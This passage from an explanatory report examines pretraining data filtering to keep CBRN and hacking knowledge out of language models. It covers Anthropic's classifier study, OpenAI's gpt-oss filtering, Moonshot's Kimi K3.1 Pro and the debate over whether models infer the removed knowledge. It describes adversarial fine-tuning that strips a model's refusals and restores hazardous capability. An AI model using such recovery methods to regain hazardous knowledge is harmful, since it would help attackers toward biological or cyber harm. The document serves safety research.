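The companies that build the largest models have the computing power to train filtered models far larger than those in the public studies, which have a few billion parameters, but they disclose little about pretraining. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that this is for competitive reasons and because of copyright risk. However, Anthropic and OpenAI each published results on filtering in August 2025, the month *Deep Ignorance* came out.

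### Anthropic's choice of classifier

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) pretrained models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They used a classifier to score every document in the corpus and removed those that scored above a threshold.

They first compared several kinds of classifier.

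| Classifier | How it scores a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional | Checks the document against written rules on CBRN content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fine-tuned constitutional | Applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict the document | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
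| FastText | Uses learned representations of words and word pairs | A very small classifier |
| Named entities | Counts how densely hazardous names from a list occur | String matching |

The holdout-loss method uses a "canary" model that has seen harmful CBRN text, either in fine-tuning or in its prompt. Such a model predicts similar text better than an ordinary one does, so a large value of

h(x) = L_ordinary(x) − L_canary(x)

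suggests that document x is harmful.

The team had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless examples by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 on these examples, and the fine-tuned one 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team scanned it with the small fine-tuned model. They tried that model alone, together with the list of names, and in a two-step filter with the prompted classifier.

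The ranking changed once the team pretrained models on the filtered data. The two-step filter slightly raised the models' scores on the harmful questions, although it included the classifier that had done best in the test. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit, and the team chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones. A high F1 score on generated text is therefore weak evidence that a filter will keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge.

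### A third of the margin above chance

Chen and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same number of training examples by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. Unlike the filtered Deep Ignorance models, the filtered model did not have to train on repeated documents, but it trained on some that the unfiltered model did not.

They measured the target knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP and expressed the result relative to the twin:

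score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (twin's accuracy − chance).

The twin answered 33.7% of the questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%, while guessing would give 25%. The score is 5.8 / 8.7, or 0.67, so the filter removed a third of the twin's margin above chance. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, about 9% of the twin's accuracy. Anthropic gives each accuracy an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the reduction in the margin is roughly between 28% and 39%.

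At the same threshold, the filtered model showed no significant drop on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others.

The twin's low score, 33.7%, makes Anthropic's result harder to interpret. It is far below the Deep Ignorance twin's score on WMDP's biology questions, and below what always picking the longest answer would score there. Anthropic's twin either knew little of the subject or took a harder version of the test. Anthropic calls the model medium-sized but gives no parameter count. Some of the twin's 8.7-point margin over chance may also have been test-taking skill, which a CBRN filter wouldn't remove, so the filter may have removed more than a third of the actual knowledge.

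Chen and colleagues ran no relearning test and left to future work how much of the reduction an attacker could reverse by fine-tuning or through the prompt. Their experiment shows that filtering makes a model know less, but it does not establish a recovery budget. The filtered model would also make a poor reference, because it kept two-thirds of the twin's margin and any recovery ratio measured against it would be too high.

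Anthropic's later work on GRAM, the modular method, did include relearning tests that compared it with filtered models. AE Studio (2026), which led the research, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the work in July 2026 among promising ways to make open-weight models safer. AE Studio's chief executive said that the GRAM model "behaved as if it never learned that information". This slightly overstates the results of Roland and colleagues, whose method removed subjects nearly as well as filtering did.

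### What OpenAI filtered out of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b (116.8 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b (20.9 billion), on 5 August 2025. Both were trained on trillions of tokens. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. The card's description of the filtering does not include the share of text removed or the filters' error rates.

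*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. The gpt-oss models therefore differ from an ordinary model both in the hazardous text they lack and in how much harmless biology they were trained on.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger model could become in an attacker's hands. They simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar computing budget by training the model further on biology tasks. The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored a point higher. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded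 that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

This was a test of the model's maximum capability, and it differs from a relearning test in two ways. First, the team attributes most of the improvement in biology to web browsing and to removing the model's refusals, so the final scores partly reflect what the model could look up. Second, the team didn't train the model on the filtered documents. They say further pretraining on those documents might add to the gains. That experiment would have shown how much protection the filter provides.

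### A stand-in for the missing twin

To judge the effect of the data changes, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that matches it on general tests of science and mathematics and whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. They gave o4-mini the same training to reduce refusals and expected it to do better on biology, but the two models performed about equally. The team concluded that pretraining filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They added that an attacker might also gain little from pretraining gpt-oss further on biology text.

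The comparison is better evidence about halving ordinary biology text than about removing hazardous text. Wallace and colleagues identify the halving as the difference between the models and don't say whether o4-mini was trained without the CBRN filters. Halving a dataset is also a mild change. With the illustrative exponent of 0.1 used earlier for the slope of the loss curve, it would raise the loss by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%. By comparison, document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model had the same effect on medical loss as cutting compute about thirtyfold. A null result after halving is therefore expected even if thorough filtering works well.

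o4-mini is a separate model from gpt-oss with its own training, and any of the differences between them could hide a loss of biology knowledge in gpt-oss or make it look like there was one. Matching scores on general tests don't rule this out, because two models can reach the same average with different strengths.

An outside researcher who wanted to use gpt-oss as a reference for unlearning would have no unfiltered twin to set the threshold for a recovery budget. If the researcher substituted another company's model, every budget would reflect that model's strengths and weaknesses. The unlearned model also has to start as the twin, as Glarou and Jaggi's RMU models did, because applying RMU to gpt-oss itself would suppress knowledge in a model that already lacks part of it. Without the corpus or a list of what the filters removed, the researcher can't tell which text counts as the target.

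The released gpt-oss models are also finished reasoning models that had refusal training on top of data filtering. Fine-tuning them both undoes the refusal training and teaches them biology, and the two effects are hard to separate in the models' scores.

Nobody outside OpenAI could easily train an unfiltered twin of gpt-oss-120b. Pretraining the released model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, about 135 times as many as one Deep Ignorance model. Training the released model further on biology papers wouldn't produce the twin either, because material learned last may respond differently to fine-tuning than material learned throughout pretraining.

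### A larger pair with late filtering

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a comparison of two much larger models on hacking. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. According to company figures in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the filtered K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%. Nobody has independently verified the result.

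The gap may be only two tasks. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, lists scores of 85.7% for a DeepSeek model and 57.1% for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, on what appears to be the same test. All four scores are whole multiples of 1/21. If the test has 21 tasks, the filtered model solved 17 and the unfiltered one 19.

K3.1 Pro also isn't a filtered model in the sense used here. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed security material from the reinforcement-learning tasks and from the mid-training text, which a model reads between pretraining and post-training. The model had presumably already read whatever security text was in K3's pretraining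 corpus. Comparing the two models therefore tests whether a developer can avoid strengthening a skill, not what happens when the skill is never taught.

The filtered version still outperformed its predecessor at hacking. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, puts it only a few points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important security benchmark. Moonshot published only the filtered version's weights, on 5 November, so outsiders again have just one model of the pair.

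### Whether larger models infer what a filter removed

Researchers disagree about whether filtering would leave a frontier model ignorant of the filtered material. Sceptics argue that a model that knows chemistry and biology well can work out much of what a filter removed, since scientists once did so from similar background knowledge. It would use the same abilities that make it useful in a laboratory. A narrow filter would then achieve little, and one broad enough to work would make the model much less useful to legitimate biologists. Anthropic's one-third reduction and OpenAI's null result both fit this view.

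Optimists reply that an imperfect filter could also explain these results. Chen and colleagues tested a few classifiers and found that the choice mattered a great deal, while the Deep Ignorance filters reduced models to chance on cloze questions with little loss of general ability. Replacing the removed documents with ordinary biology text may prevent much of the damage to neighbouring subjects. A model can also reason its way to a general principle but not to a measurement that someone had to make in a laboratory. The optimists want to see a large filtered model compared with an otherwise identical unfiltered one before they accept that models can infer the knowledge that filtering removes.

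Rathi and Radford, and separately Roland's team, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with model size. This doesn't settle the argument, because larger filtered models still know more than smaller ones. Compute grows with roughly the square of model size, so if the thirtyfold slowdown from document filtering stayed the same at 100 billion parameters, the filtered model would know about as much medicine as an unfiltered one with 100/√30, or about 18 billion. If the slowdown grew to 300-fold, the equivalent would be about 6 billion. Sceptics who worry about misuse care about that absolute level of knowledge, while a study of unlearning needs only the gap between the filtered model and its unfiltered twin.

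Another objection to filtering is that a model with web search can look up what the filter removed. Its developer therefore has to monitor how people use it, and may see little reason to filter as well if the monitoring is good. This objection applies only to models that run on the company's own servers. Even there, the company could serve a filtered model to most users and train a copy on the removed text for registered biologists.

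The tool problem is harder for open-weight developers. The *Deep Ignorance* team doubted that a search tool would help an attacker much, but that is less reassuring now that models can carry out long tasks by themselves. Fine-tuning is another worry. On 26 October 2026, AISI, the British institute that helped build the Deep Ignorance models, reported tests of filtering on protein models in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*. Protein models train mostly on biological data and are smaller than frontier language models. Filtering was effective and selective, but it didn't necessarily withstand fine-tuning. AISI adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

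If sceptics are right about inference, large filtered models would become less useful as references as well as less safe. A filtered model that inferred most of the target would start with a loss close to its twin's and match it after a few steps of fine-tuning. The denominator of the recovery ratio would then be very small and imprecise, as it already was for Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model.
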